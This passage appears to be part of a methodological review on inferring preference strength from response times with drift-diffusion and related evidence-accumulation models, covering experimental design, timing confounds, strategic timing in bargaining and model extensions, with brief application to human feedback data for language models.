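People reverse weak preferences more often than strong ones, so researchers can ask the same question twice to test whether decision speed is related to preference strength, without using a formula for utility. In the experiments on delayed payments and bets, people answered every question twice. Konovalov and Krajbich found that people's first answers about delayed payments took a median of 1.36 seconds when they later reversed them and 1.17 seconds when they repeated them. For bets, the medians were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. The three-second limit on the delay choices may have narrowed the gap for those choices by cutting off the slowest answers.

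The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the estimated utility difference. Under the simple drift-diffusion model, it should have disappeared, because choice and response time are independent for a given question. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that the same question can be harder on one occasion than on another. A slow answer may then reveal momentary hesitation that the person's average preference does not capture.

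A slow response is still only weak evidence that a particular answer doesn't reflect the person's preferences. The researchers split each person's choices into a faster and a slower half. For bets, the faster choices agreed with the person's estimated preferences 89% of the time and the slower ones 80%. For delayed payments, the figures were 79% and 71%.

A pricing task leads to a similar result. People sometimes choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down, which economists call a preference reversal. Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues found in *Preference Reversals* (2016) that choices took significantly longer when they went against the person's own prices than when they agreed with them. Because the prices come from a different task, the response times cannot have influenced them through model fitting.

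### Predicting new choices

A more practical test is whether response times help predict choices a person has not made yet. This also avoids the circularity of estimating utilities from choices and times together, because the test uses different choices from those used to estimate the utilities.

*Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) compared a drift-diffusion model fitted to choices and times with a logistic model fitted to choices alone. In two experiments, the diffusion model predicted new choices more accurately, and it also predicted how long they would take. But according to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, its predictions of how often a given person would choose a given snack in Clithero's food-choice data were off by 21 percentage points on average.

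*Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions*, the abstract of a talk, reports the same advantage over a logit model in a series of consumer experiments. The improvement was larger for predicting the choices of new consumers than for predicting further choices by consumers already observed. That is plausible if response times mostly make up for a lack of choice data, because there are no earlier choices to use for a new consumer.

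Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani studied risky choice, where standard methods predict poorly. They used two existing datasets in which people saw the same pairs of lotteries many times. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 each in a brain scanner. The researchers took one lottery as a reference and used only the choices that involved it. If a person quickly chose lottery A over the reference but slowly chose lottery B over it, that person probably preferred A to B. The researchers used such comparisons to predict the choices between the remaining lotteries.

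The method correctly predicted 76% of choices in the larger dataset and 72% in the smaller one. Four standard models estimated each person's attitude to risk from the same choices without using response times, and the best of them correctly predicted 60% and 59%. The method's accuracy varied widely between people. In the smaller dataset, it predicted every choice of at least one person and only a third of another's.

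Part of the gap of 13 to 16 points comes from the standard models' assumptions rather than from response times. Those models require each person's utilities to follow a curve with one adjustable number, and the new method both drops that restriction and adds response times. A fairer comparison would rank the lotteries by how often each one beat the reference, using no curve and no response times.

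Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani had a related difficulty when they tried to predict how often a person would choose each lottery. These predictions required a stronger assumption about noise. In the larger dataset, the method's average error was 21 percentage points, compared with 14 for the best standard model. In the smaller dataset, it was 26 points, compared with 19. No standard model was reliable either, since the one that did best in the larger dataset did worst in the smaller.

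### How consistent the relation is

In the largest recent comparison, the relation between decision speed and preference strength depended heavily on the task. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, combined 14 public datasets with 1,388 people and almost 200,000 choices. They fitted a diffusion model whose drift came from cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. The expected tendency to choose faster when preferences are stronger was much clearer in some datasets than in others. The model fitted well where this tendency was clear and badly where it was weak.

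The evidence-accumulation model fitted poorly when people accepted or rejected a single bet or chose between simple lotteries, but reasonably well when both lotteries had more than one possible prize. Konovalov and Krajbich used simple bets, so their clear results may not be typical of such tasks. The model may fit simple bets poorly because people decide them by a rule of thumb and so have little evidence to accumulate.

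Including response times also made little difference to the preferences that Hellmann and Pachur estimated. The estimates agreed well with those from choices alone, with concordance between 0.73 and 0.87, even where the model described the times badly. That robustness is reassuring, but people in these datasets made more than 140 choices each on average, enough to largely determine the estimates without response times. Response times add more when there are only a few choices per person.

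Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner but points the same way. Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that journal editors take longer to decide on a paper when its quality makes the decision close. In 2025, Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich found that the time eBay sellers take to answer an offer depends on how good the offer seems. These decisions are far slower than the laboratory ones, most of which took between one and three seconds.

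Konovalov and Krajbich caution that their results may not extend to slow, complex decisions, where a long pause can mean careful thought instead of indifference. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise describe response times as an often noisy and confounded sign of preference strength. This matters when people compare long texts to supply data for reward models.

### How people read each other's speed

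Gates and colleagues reported in 2021 that observers thought a person liked a chosen item more if the person had chosen it quickly. The observers also used both the person's earlier choices and decision times to predict what the person would pick from a new pair.

Such judgments could reflect only a shared belief about hesitation, so it matters whether they are accurate. The conference abstract *It's not all about choices* proposed to separate what observers learn about a person's social preferences from choices and what they learn from response times. Bavard and colleagues published an experiment along these lines in 2024. Observers watched someone divide money and saw the choices, the response times, both or neither. Those who saw only the response times could still infer how the person liked to divide the money, though less accurately than those who saw the choices.

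Response times can reveal preferences that people want to keep private. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that where nearly everyone supports one candidate, a long stay in the voting booth may suggest that a voter disagrees, even though the ballot is secret. Buyers who know that a seller is timing them could also control their speed to hide how much they want something.

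## Recording response times and controlling for other causes of delay

Response times are good evidence of preference strength only when most of their variation comes from weighing the options. People also slow down because a text is long or they are being careful, and some answer quickly because they have no opinion. An experimenter can design the task to remove some of these effects, but has to measure or balance out the rest.

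### Timing a single choice

Standard evidence-accumulation models describe one uninterrupted decision that ends in one response. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises experimenters to build tasks with the same structure. The person should see two options and have to pick one, with a single response. A "no preference" button would add an outcome that the two-boundary model lacks, and people would use it to avoid the slow decisions that are most informative about weak preferences.

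Any question other than the choice itself should appear on the next screen, after the response time has been recorded. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), people compared two solutions to a combinatorial problem by choosing among "definitely left", "slightly left", "slightly right" and "definitely right". The median response time was 10.8 seconds, and people spent part of that time deciding how strongly to answer.

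Timing should start when both options appear in full, and the options should stay unchanged until the person answers. If one option loads late, the evidence changes partway through the decision. Making people wait for a signal before they answer is worse, because they may have already decided. A key press is a good way to stop timing. Boag and colleagues put the average time for a key press at about 160 milliseconds, compared with 60 for an eye movement, and warn that mouse responses start less consistently.

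Two experiments in one paper show how much tasks can differ in what their response times include. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) analyzed choices between $25 now and a larger sum later. The $25 never changed, so the screen showed only the delayed offer, and people pressed a button to accept or reject it. In another experiment, people read how much they could earn from a group project, typed a contribution between 0 and 40, and clicked "OK". Response times in the group-project experiment therefore include reading, arithmetic and typing. They are adequate for comparing quick people with slow ones, but not for estimating a drift rate.

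If the pause before each question always lasts one second, people learn to anticipate the options and some respond too early. Boag and colleagues recommend drawing the pause at random from an exponential distribution with a mean of about 0.7 seconds, within limits of roughly 0.2 and 5 seconds. With an exponential distribution, people can't use the time they have already waited to predict how much longer the wait will be.

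Practice trials keep task learning out of the data, but people's behavior keeps changing after practice ends. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), participants had two hours to solve up to 75 puzzles in random order. They became faster and less accurate over time, although the participants who sped up most did not necessarily lose the most accuracy. An experimenter who asked all the close questions first would mistake some of this speeding up for stronger preferences on the later questions. Random order prevents this, and including each question's position in the analysis removes some of the remaining noise.

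Boag and colleagues also recommend questions hard enough to produce errors 5 to 35% of the time. In a preference task, an error means choosing the option the person usually likes less. With a boundary of 1, that range corresponds to drifts between about 0.3 and 1.5. It excludes the strong preferences, where response times add the most information. A sensible compromise is to include enough close questions to estimate the boundary, then use that estimate to interpret response times on questions where the preference is strong.

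### Very fast and very slow answers

An answer given 100 milliseconds after the options appear cannot depend on them, since the key press alone usually takes longer. Someone who answers after a minute may have been reading a message. In the discounting study by Chabris and colleagues, one answer took 59 seconds. A single answer that slow would raise the mean of 100 typical answers from the study by about 16%.

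But a cutoff for slow answers also removes genuine ones, mostly from people with weak preferences. Suppose the boundary is 1 and a researcher discards every decision that takes longer than 2 time units. Under the drift-diffusion model, this removes about 9% of answers at a drift of 0.5 and 0.3% at a drift of 2. The ratio of mean choice to mean time then estimates the drift of 0.5 as 0.61 and the drift of 2 as 2.02. The cutoff therefore makes the weak preference look 23% stronger than it is but hardly changes the estimate of the strong one.

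Researchers should fix the cutoffs before they see the data, because otherwise they can pick the ones that give the result they hoped for. They should also report how many answers each cutoff removed from each question. When the options are text, the lower limit should depend on their length, since three seconds is enough to read two snack names but not two paragraphs. Boag and colleagues also suggest showing a message such as "Too fast!" after a hasty answer, which discourages guessing during the experiment.

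A short deadline has the same effect as a cutoff, and it can also make people accept less evidence as time runs out. In the bargaining experiments described below, the researchers first ran sessions without a limit and then set a limit that people rarely reached. Researchers also need a rule for trials that reach the deadline. In one of the experiments that Krajbich and colleagues analyzed, the computer picked the fair option for anyone who had not answered within 10 seconds, so they excluded those trials.

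### Non-decision time and the bias it leaves

If some non-decision time stays in the data, it inflates the mean time and so lowers the ratio of mean choice to mean time. With a boundary of 1 and 0.3 units of non-decision time left in, the ratio is

$$\frac{E[z]}{E[T]+0.3} = \frac{\tanh(v)}{\tanh(v)/v + 0.3}$$

| True drift | Mean choice | Mean recorded time | Estimated drift | Estimate as a share of the true drift |
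|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 1.224 | 0.38 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.762 | 1.062 | 0.72 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.782 | 1.23 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.632 | 1.58 | 53% |

Estimates of strong preferences shrink most, as in the earlier example, where half a second was left in the response time. However strong the preference, the estimate cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

The estimates keep the right order but are no longer additive. If the true drifts are 1 for A against B and 2 for B against C, and so 3 for A against C, the estimates for the first two pairs sum to 1.95, but the estimate for A against C is 1.58. An analyst could take this as evidence against a single utility scale when the only error was in the timing.

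Choices and times together can reveal the leftover amount. Let $x = av$, which is half the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better option. The mean response time is then

$$E[\text{response time}] = a^2\,\frac{\tanh(x)}{x} + \text{non-decision time}$$

Mean response time is a straight-line function of $\tanh(x)/x$, and the intercept is the non-decision time. For example, a person might pick the better option 73.1% of the time on one question, with a mean response time of 1.224 units, and 98.2% of the time on another, with a mean of 0.782 units. Since $x$ is half the log odds of picking the better option, it is 0.5 for the first question and 2 for the second, so $\tanh(x)/x$ is 0.924 and 0.482. The line through the two points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.3. The method requires enough repetitions of each question to measure the choice frequencies, and it assumes that both questions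 share a boundary and a non-decision time.

A separate task can provide a check on non-decision time. The experimenter shows the same screens but asks people to press the key on the side with a colored border. This takes almost no weighing of the options, so the response times come close to non-decision time. However, spotting the border is a small decision, and people may look less carefully at the options than they would when choosing between them. The fastest genuine answers in the main task also set an upper limit on non-decision time, because each includes some decision time.

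It is rarely safe to assume that everyone has the same non-decision time. Boag and colleagues cite findings that older people have longer non-decision times and that time pressure can shorten them. They also caution that models sometimes estimate non-decision time less reliably than their other parameters.

### Reading time

Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant when the options are pictures. This is much harder to do with text. Someone who reads four words a second needs 50 seconds to read two answers of 100 words each. A 10% error in estimating that person's reading speed changes the estimated reading time by about 5 seconds, which is longer than most of the full response times in the laboratory experiments on food and money.

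Controlling for word count only partly corrects for reading time, because two texts of equal length can take different times to read and understand. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports six experiments in which people answered questions about explanations of varying complexity. Extra lines, more terms per line, new concepts and repeated variables tended to lengthen response times, but by different amounts.

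Reading times that differ between questions are worse than a constant error because they can reverse the estimated order of preference strength. With a boundary of 1 again, a question with a drift of 1 and 0.3 units of uncorrected reading time gives an estimate of 0.72. A question with a drift of 2 and 1 unit of uncorrected reading time gives 0.65, so the stronger preference looks weaker.

Researchers can show the prompt first and start the clock when the two answers appear. This is safer than starting it when people press a key to show they have finished reading both answers. Readers begin to judge a text while reading it, and many will have decided by the time they press the key, so a time recorded from then would leave out much of the decision. Researchers can estimate reading time from a separate group who read the same answers for another purpose.

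Researchers can also edit the answers to similar lengths, or compare response times only among pairs of similar length and difficulty. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest grouping comparisons by text complexity as well as by annotator. None of these methods completely separates reading time from deciding time, because the two overlap when people compare texts.

### Caution and time pressure

Caution and weak preferences both slow answers, but caution makes them more consistent, while weak preferences make them less so. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by how consistent the answers to a repeated question are, but not from a single slow answer.

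Response times can vary much more between people than between questions. *Unpacking Interpretability* found that measured differences between the two solutions explained 0.4% of the variation in response times, and that including differences between participants raised this to about 60%. The 0.4% is not an estimate of how much preference strength would explain, because the study measured properties of the solutions, not how much each person liked them. But because participants differed so much, an analyst should compare a person's times with that same person's other times before comparing people.

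A person's caution can also change during a session. Boag and colleagues describe participants who become impatient and trade accuracy for speed so they can finish sooner. If the boundary fell from 1.2 to 0.8 while drift stayed at 1, the ratio of mean choice to mean time would rise from 0.83 to 1.25. Breaks and shorter sessions help, as does repeating a few early questions at the end to check whether the person now answers them faster.

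Instructions about speed should come before the options appear and be the same for every question. Boag and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure changed the rate of accumulation as well as the boundary, so an analyst should allow for both.

### Habitual and expected answers

Some people lean toward one answer before they see the options. They may favor the left-hand key, or have learned that the answer from the newer chatbot usually wins. The drift-diffusion model represents this bias by starting the running total closer to one boundary.

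Suppose someone with no preference has a boundary of 1 but starts at +0.4 instead of 0. This person picks the first option 70% of the time and takes 0.84 units of time on average. The ratio of mean choice to mean time then gives an estimated drift of 0.48, although the true drift is zero.

Choices of the favored option are also faster, averaging 0.68 units compared with 1.21 for the other option. The simple model with an unbiased start predicts no such gap, so a gap may indicate a biased start, although other departures from the model can also produce one.

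Showing each option equally often on the left and right removes the effect of favoring one side. The head start then adds 0.4 to the total on half the trials and subtracts 0.4 on the other half, so it cancels, and the identity $aE[z] = vE[T]$ holds exactly for the averages over both arrangements. Swapping sides does not remove the effect of a habit tied to the content, such as always picking the longer answer. To control for such habits, an experimenter can hide the source of each answer and choose questions so that the longer answer is better only half the time.

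### Why a fast choice need not be intuitive

Many researchers have used response times to decide which choices are intuitive, starting from dual-process theories, which distinguish two kinds of thinking. *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), a commentary on the paper by Krajbich and colleagues, explains that one kind is triggered automatically by a stimulus, and the other is deliberate and depends on working memory. Automatic thinking should be fast, but it does not necessarily follow that a fast choice was automatic. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided quickly gave more to a group project, and inferred that cooperation is intuitive.

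Krajbich and colleagues argue against inferring from a fast choice that it was instinctive, because a choice can also be fast when the preference is strong. People offered excellent ales and cheap bourbons will choose ale quickly, and people offered cheap ales and excellent bourbons will choose bourbon quickly, so neither experiment shows which drink people favor by instinct.

The researchers tested the argument on 25 people who each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. People chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and those who chose it most often had the largest gap in speed. At equal utility differences, the researchers found no significant difference in speed between selfish and generous choices, so the faster selfish choices may not mean that selfishness is intuitive.

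They also produced such a gap by selecting questions. Across all 216 questions about $25 now or more later, people chose the immediate money 53% of the time, and the two answers did not differ significantly in speed. The researchers then kept only the 140 questions that made the immediate money look better to a typical person. In this subset of the same data, immediate choices took 1.15 seconds and delayed ones 1.26, a significant difference.

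In the group-project experiment, 175 students decided how much of 40 units to contribute. Each unit contributed gave every member of a group of four 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, depending on the version, so students gave up less by contributing when the return was higher.

| Return to each member | Average contribution | Quicker half of students | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
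| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Students who decided quickly gave less than slower students when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. The difference in the middle row could be due to chance. If fast decisions revealed an instinct to cooperate, the quick deciders should have given more in all three versions.

These results undermine the inference from speed, but they do not show that people lack generous or selfish instincts. Krajbich and colleagues say that their data do not bear directly on experiments that use time pressure to provoke intuitive answers. In the first two experiments, they estimated utilities from the same choices they timed, and 25 people are too few to rule out a small difference. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, reports another objection, that the faster of two groups may still be taking long enough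 to deliberate; nearly three seconds is enough time to think about how to divide money.

Experimenters comparing the speed of two kinds of answer should therefore compare them at equal preference strength. They could get nearly the same result by using questions on which each person chooses each kind of answer about half the time, but they would have to tailor the questions to each person.

### Complex options and giving up

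People often take longer to choose between complicated options, even when one is clearly better once they understand it. A bet with six possible prizes takes more work to evaluate than a bet with two. Complexity produces slow answers that vary from one occasion to the next, much as a weak preference does, but it affects nearly everyone who sees the question, whatever their tastes. An analyst who records the number of prizes or the length of the text can compare questions of similar complexity.

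Very complex options can instead shorten response times. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, models a person who does not know which of two options is better and loses utility with every moment spent finding out. The evidence is a noisy running total, as in the drift-diffusion model, but the person chooses the boundary. When the evidence is strong, the person decides quickly. When it is very weak, even long thought would hardly help, so the person soon guesses. Gonçalves proves that accuracy always falls as problems get harder, while the average time first rises and then falls.

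The table shows this solution for a case in which the better option is worth 1 more than the other, each unit of time reduces the payoff by 0.1, and both options are equally likely to be the better one.

| Strength of the evidence (size of the drift) | Boundary the person chooses | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time | Mean choice divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
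| 0.25 | 0.62 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 75% | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 88% | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 94% | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 99% | 0.52 | 1.87 |

The person decides faster on the hardest question than on the easiest, so someone who looked only at response times would rank the hardest comparison as the clearest preference. Using the choices as well gives the right order, but the ratio in the last column rises only 10% when the drift doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

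People can give up in this way only if they recognize early that a problem is hard. In a revised version, Gonçalves (2026) shows that if people do not adjust their stopping rule to the difficulty, response time keeps increasing with complexity. Which pattern applies probably depends on the material. A dense page of statistics looks difficult at once, but a fluent answer with a subtle factual error does not. If several people give fast, inconsistent answers to the same few questions, that would suggest they are giving up.

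Gonçalves also proposes a test that doesn't require knowing which option is better. The experimenter pays people one extra cent for choosing a particular option and measures how much more often they choose it. In the model, the cent changes choices more in complex problems, because people are less sure which option is better. When the test is applied to preferences, a strong response is ambiguous, because a person who fully understands two options but likes them about equally would also respond strongly to the cent.

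### Conflict and missing opinions

Someone may also hesitate between two options because both matter a great deal. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person must choose whether a runaway trolley spares their mother or 1,000 strangers, and in the other, whether it spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag. The person has strong, conflicting priorities in the first case and only weak ones in the second, but the Bradley–Terry model reduces both to a small difference in score.

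Flanigan and Si do not study response times, but timing alone would probably not distinguish the two cases reliably. A person might deliberate for a long time over the first and quickly pick at random in the second. But they might also settle the first at once by a rule, such as always protecting family, and the fast response would make a conflict look like a strong preference.

The most direct control is to ask participants whether they were undecided and why. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. A timed study can keep the forced choice and ask about indecision on the next screen, with separate answers for "I don't mind" and "both matter too much". Adding a small bonus to one option may also help distinguish these cases, because it should sway someone who is indifferent but may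 not sway someone who is torn.

Some people answer without holding any view. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this old finding from opinion surveys to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments. When the researchers removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently from two datasets of such judgments, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

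Consistency checks include asking the same question in another session, rewording it and changing the order of the options. People with weak but real preferences will also fail some of these checks, so excluding everyone who answers inconsistently would make preferences seem stronger than they are.

Response times can help distinguish a weak preference, which tends to produce slow, inconsistent answers, from a missing opinion, which can produce fast, inconsistent ones. Suppose half of a person's answers reflect a drift of 0.5 with a boundary of 1, and the other half are random guesses that take 0.2 units. The mean time falls to 0.56, which by itself would suggest a drift of about 1.65. The ratio of mean choice to mean time gives 0.41, much closer to the true drift, because the guesses pull the mean choice toward zero as well as shortening the mean time. This ratio helps only with repeated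 or similar questions, because a quick guess on a single question looks like a strong preference.

### When people know someone is timing them

A person who gains from appearing eager or reluctant may respond faster or slower on purpose. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, tested this with a bargaining game. The computer gave each buyer a private value between 0 and 100 for a voucher, and a seller named a price. If the buyer refused, the seller could make one more offer, but any gains from a deal were then worth 20% less.

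Buyers took longer to refuse better offers. At a price of 40, for example, a buyer with a value of 60 took longer on average to refuse than one with a value of 50. When the researchers displayed buyers' times as numbers, 57 of the 66 people playing seller tended to ask more from slower buyers, so hesitating cost buyers money.

In another experiment, 90 people bargained in two rounds. In one round, the seller saw a message as soon as the buyer had decided. In the other, the buyer's decision stayed hidden until 11 seconds had passed. Among people in their second round, buyers whose sellers could see their timing refused and accepted offers faster than those whose timing was hidden. They sped up to look less interested, but their times still reflected how good the offer was. In the first round, the researchers found little evidence that either side used timing, perhaps because inexperienced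 players had not thought to watch for it.

Buyers in this game gained by being quick, but in other settings people may gain by waiting. For example, a seller who accepts an offer at once reveals that a lower one might have succeeded. Researchers could detect either kind of manipulation by comparing people who know that the other side can see their response times with people who know that it can't. The best control is to remove the incentive by hiding response times from anyone who could use them against the person and by not tying pay to speed. The 11-second wait hid response times in this way.

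*Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* reports that eBay buyers and sellers take hours longer to respond when they accept a poor offer or reject a good one. A buyer who rejects a price chooses to disclose the rejection, but the delay can also reveal how close they came to accepting, which they did not choose to disclose.

A company can time people without their noticing, and someone who agrees to answer a question has not obviously consented to having their response time measured. Participants in the bargaining experiments gave written consent, and buyers whose response times were visible to sellers knew this. Telling people they are being timed may change how fast they answer, but the buyers' response times stayed informative even when they knew, so the need for good data is a weak justification for timing people secretly.

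## Choosing an evidence-accumulation model and testing its fit

The simple drift-diffusion model predicts that, for any one question, the time a person takes is unrelated to the option they pick. Real choices often violate this prediction. Several extensions of the model each relax one assumption to explain a particular violation, and some violations distort estimates of preference strength more than others.

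| Model | What it adds | Pattern that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (EZ) | Nothing | People pick the less-liked option as quickly as the preferred one |
| Full diffusion | Drift and starting point vary between answers | Choices of the less-liked option are slower, or faster |
| Falling boundary | The person needs less evidence as time passes | Late choices are less consistent, and very slow ones are rare |
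| Attentional | Drift depends on where the person looks | People favor what they looked at longer |
| Race | Each option has its own accumulator | There are more than two options, or choices between good options are faster |

### The simple model

For each question, the simple model has three unknowns: the drift, the boundary and the non-decision time. The EZ diffusion model is a quick way to calculate them from the choice frequency and the mean and variance of the response times. The choice frequency gives the product of drift and boundary, and the variance separates the two. Drift and boundary together predict the mean decision time, and subtracting this from the mean response time gives the non-decision time. For example, if someone picks the preferred option 88% of the time, with a mean response time of 1.06 and a standard deviation of 0.58, the drift is 1, the boundary is 1 and the non-decision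 time is 0.3.

A model with three unknowns can match three statistics from almost any process, so an exact fit to one question is no evidence for the model. According to *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, the simple diffusion model can account for most patterns in response-time experiments but has difficulty when errors and correct answers differ in average speed.

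### Variable drift and variable starting points

The full diffusion model lets the drift vary between answers to the same question, because a person's attention wanders and different reasons for choosing an option come to mind on different occasions. If the boundary is 1 and the drift is 2 on half of occasions and 0.5 on the other half, choices of the less-liked option take 0.90 units of time on average and choices of the preferred option take 0.67. Choices of the less-liked option are slower because people make them mostly when the drift is low, and low drift also slows decisions.

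A variable starting point has the opposite effect. Suppose the drift and boundary are both 1, and the running total starts at +0.4 half the time and at −0.4 the other half. The less-liked option is chosen mostly when the total starts close to its boundary, so those choices are faster, taking 0.55 time units on average compared with 0.69 for the preferred option.

These head starts cancel in the ratio of mean choice to mean time, just as they do when an experimenter swaps the options' sides. But variable drift biases the ratio, because slow occasions contribute more to the mean time. In the earlier example, the average drift is 1.25 but the ratio is 1.01. If both drifts were 1.25 higher, the average would be 2.5 and the ratio 2.29. A twofold difference in strength would therefore look like a 2.3-fold one, which is a modest error for most purposes.

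When a dataset contains both fast and slow errors, researchers combine the two kinds of variability. *Vision for the blind* did this but still had trouble fitting the fastest errors, and it raised its cutoff for fast guesses from 200 to 280 milliseconds mainly to improve that part of the fit. Extra parameters also require more data, and *Model Complexity in Diffusion Modeling* argues for leaving some of them out.

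### Boundaries that fall over time

If the boundary changes during a decision, the consistency of choices changes with it. Let $b(t)$ be the boundary at time $t$. Among answers given at that moment, the odds of picking the preferred option are $e^{2vb(t)}$, the same formula as before with $b(t)$ in place of $a$. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) prove that accuracy on a single question falls steadily over time if and only if the boundary does. They count a choice as accurate if it agrees with the person's own earlier ratings.

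They also explain why a sensible person might accept less evidence as time passes. The person must decide when more thinking stops being worth the time it takes. Suppose they know that one option is better by a fixed amount, but not which one. If the running total is near zero after a long time, the evidence has canceled out and they are back where they started, so the best boundary is constant.

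Now suppose the person doesn't know how far apart the options are. A total near zero after a long time suggests that they are about equally good, so a wrong choice would cost little. Each further moment of thought also changes the person's estimate less than the one before. Both are reasons to settle for less evidence. After a long time, the best boundary is close to

$$b(t) = \frac{1}{2c\,(1/\sigma_0^2 + t/\alpha^2)}$$

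where $c$ is the cost of time, $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance the person expects in the utilities, and $\alpha$ is the noise in the evidence about each option. The boundary eventually shrinks toward zero in proportion to $1/t$, although for some values it rises first.

With a constant boundary, a slow answer suggests a weak preference, but slow and fast answers to the same question are equally likely to favor the option the person really prefers. With a falling boundary, slow answers are less likely to favor that option. If the boundary is $1/(1+t)$ and the drift is 1, people pick the preferred option 83% of the time when they answer at $t = 0.25$, 73% at $t = 1$ and 62% at $t = 3$.

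A long response time points to a weaker preference if the boundary falls over time than if it stays constant. For a single answer at time $t$, the drift that makes the observation most likely is $b(t)/t$, where $b(t)$ is the boundary at that time. An answer at time 3 suggests a drift of 0.33 if the boundary is always 1, but only 0.08 if it has fallen to 0.25.

Fudenberg and colleagues point out that people expect houses to differ in value more than lunches do, so people should deliberate longer over two houses than over two lunches with the same utility difference. Response times therefore shouldn't be used to compare preference strength between such different kinds of choice.

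A test of the theory used food choices by 39 people, with the difference between each person's ratings as the drift. A falling boundary fitted significantly better than a constant one for 36 of them. But the fitted model did not let drift vary between choices with the same rating difference, so some of the effects attributed to the boundary may have had other causes. A direct comparison of response times was less clear. Only 12 people were significantly faster when they chose the higher-rated food than when they chose the lower-rated one, and nobody was significantly slower. Each person made only 100 choices, which left few choices of the lower-rated food to compare.

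Variable drift and falling boundaries both make late choices less accurate, as *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* notes. Pooling easy and hard questions has the same effect even if the boundary is constant. The slowest answers can help tell these explanations apart, because a falling boundary cuts off the long tail of response times.

The case for a falling boundary is clearest when people choose under a deadline. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 22 people had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of images with known money values. The original researchers had assumed that the boundary stayed constant within each choice and concluded that people lowered it for hard choices. But that model predicted far more very slow answers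 than people gave. A model in which the boundary fell during each choice fitted much better, and its boundary was, if anything, higher for hard choices.

The original finding of a lower boundary on hard questions was probably an artifact of fitting a model with a constant boundary. The boundary falls during each choice, and hard choices take longer, so they end when it is lower.

However, falling boundaries are not universal. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* cites several studies of human choices, including a large reanalysis of published data, that found little or no support for them.

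### Where the person looks

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, collected the food choices that Fudenberg and colleagues later analyzed. The 39 participants rated 70 foods from −10 to 10, then chose between pairs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the researchers' attentional model, the drift switches between two values:

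$$v = \begin{cases} d\,(r_A - \theta r_B) & \text{while looking at A} \\ d\,(\theta r_A - r_B) & \text{while looking at B} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the ratings, $d$ sets the overall speed, and $\theta$ discounts the rating of the food the person isn't looking at. If $\theta$ is 1, gaze has no effect and the model is the ordinary one. The best estimate for the whole group was 0.3, significantly below 1. When the researchers fitted the model to each person separately, the average was 0.52, and 35 of the 39 people had a value below 1.

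Suppose both foods have a rating of 7 and $\theta$ is 0.3. The drift is 4.9$d$ toward whichever food the person is looking at. If they spend 60% of the time looking at A, the average drift is 0.98$d$ toward A. With gaze equally divided, a gap of 1.5 rating points would produce the same average drift. An analyst without gaze data would read this drift as a preference for A.

Two patterns in the data motivated this model. People tended to choose the food they had looked at last, unless it was much worse, and they favored the one they had looked at longer even after the researchers adjusted for the ratings. The length of a typical look hardly depended on the food's rating, which suggests that people weren't simply looking longer at foods they already favored. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* also cites experiments in which gaze itself influenced the choice.

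The attentional model also predicts faster choices when a person likes both foods a lot. If both had a rating of 2 instead of 7, the drift would be only 1.4$d$ in either direction, and the running total would usually take longer to reach a boundary. A person may therefore choose quickly because both options are good rather than because one is much better.

Because gaze differs on every trial, the attentional model is slow to fit. Many researchers have therefore replaced the changing drift with its average over the trial and used the formulas for constant drift. *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* (Liu, Fengler and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimates from this shortcut can converge to the wrong values, however much data the researcher collects. The average depends on when the decision ended, which the model is supposed to predict.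 In the paper's example, with a single boundary at 1 and a drift of 2 that stops after 0.5 units of time, the shortcut's formula gives 1.13 for the probability that the decision comes after the drift has stopped, when the true probability is 0.37. Estimates of the effect of gaze therefore need an exact method, though the result doesn't overturn every conclusion based on the shortcut.

### Races between options

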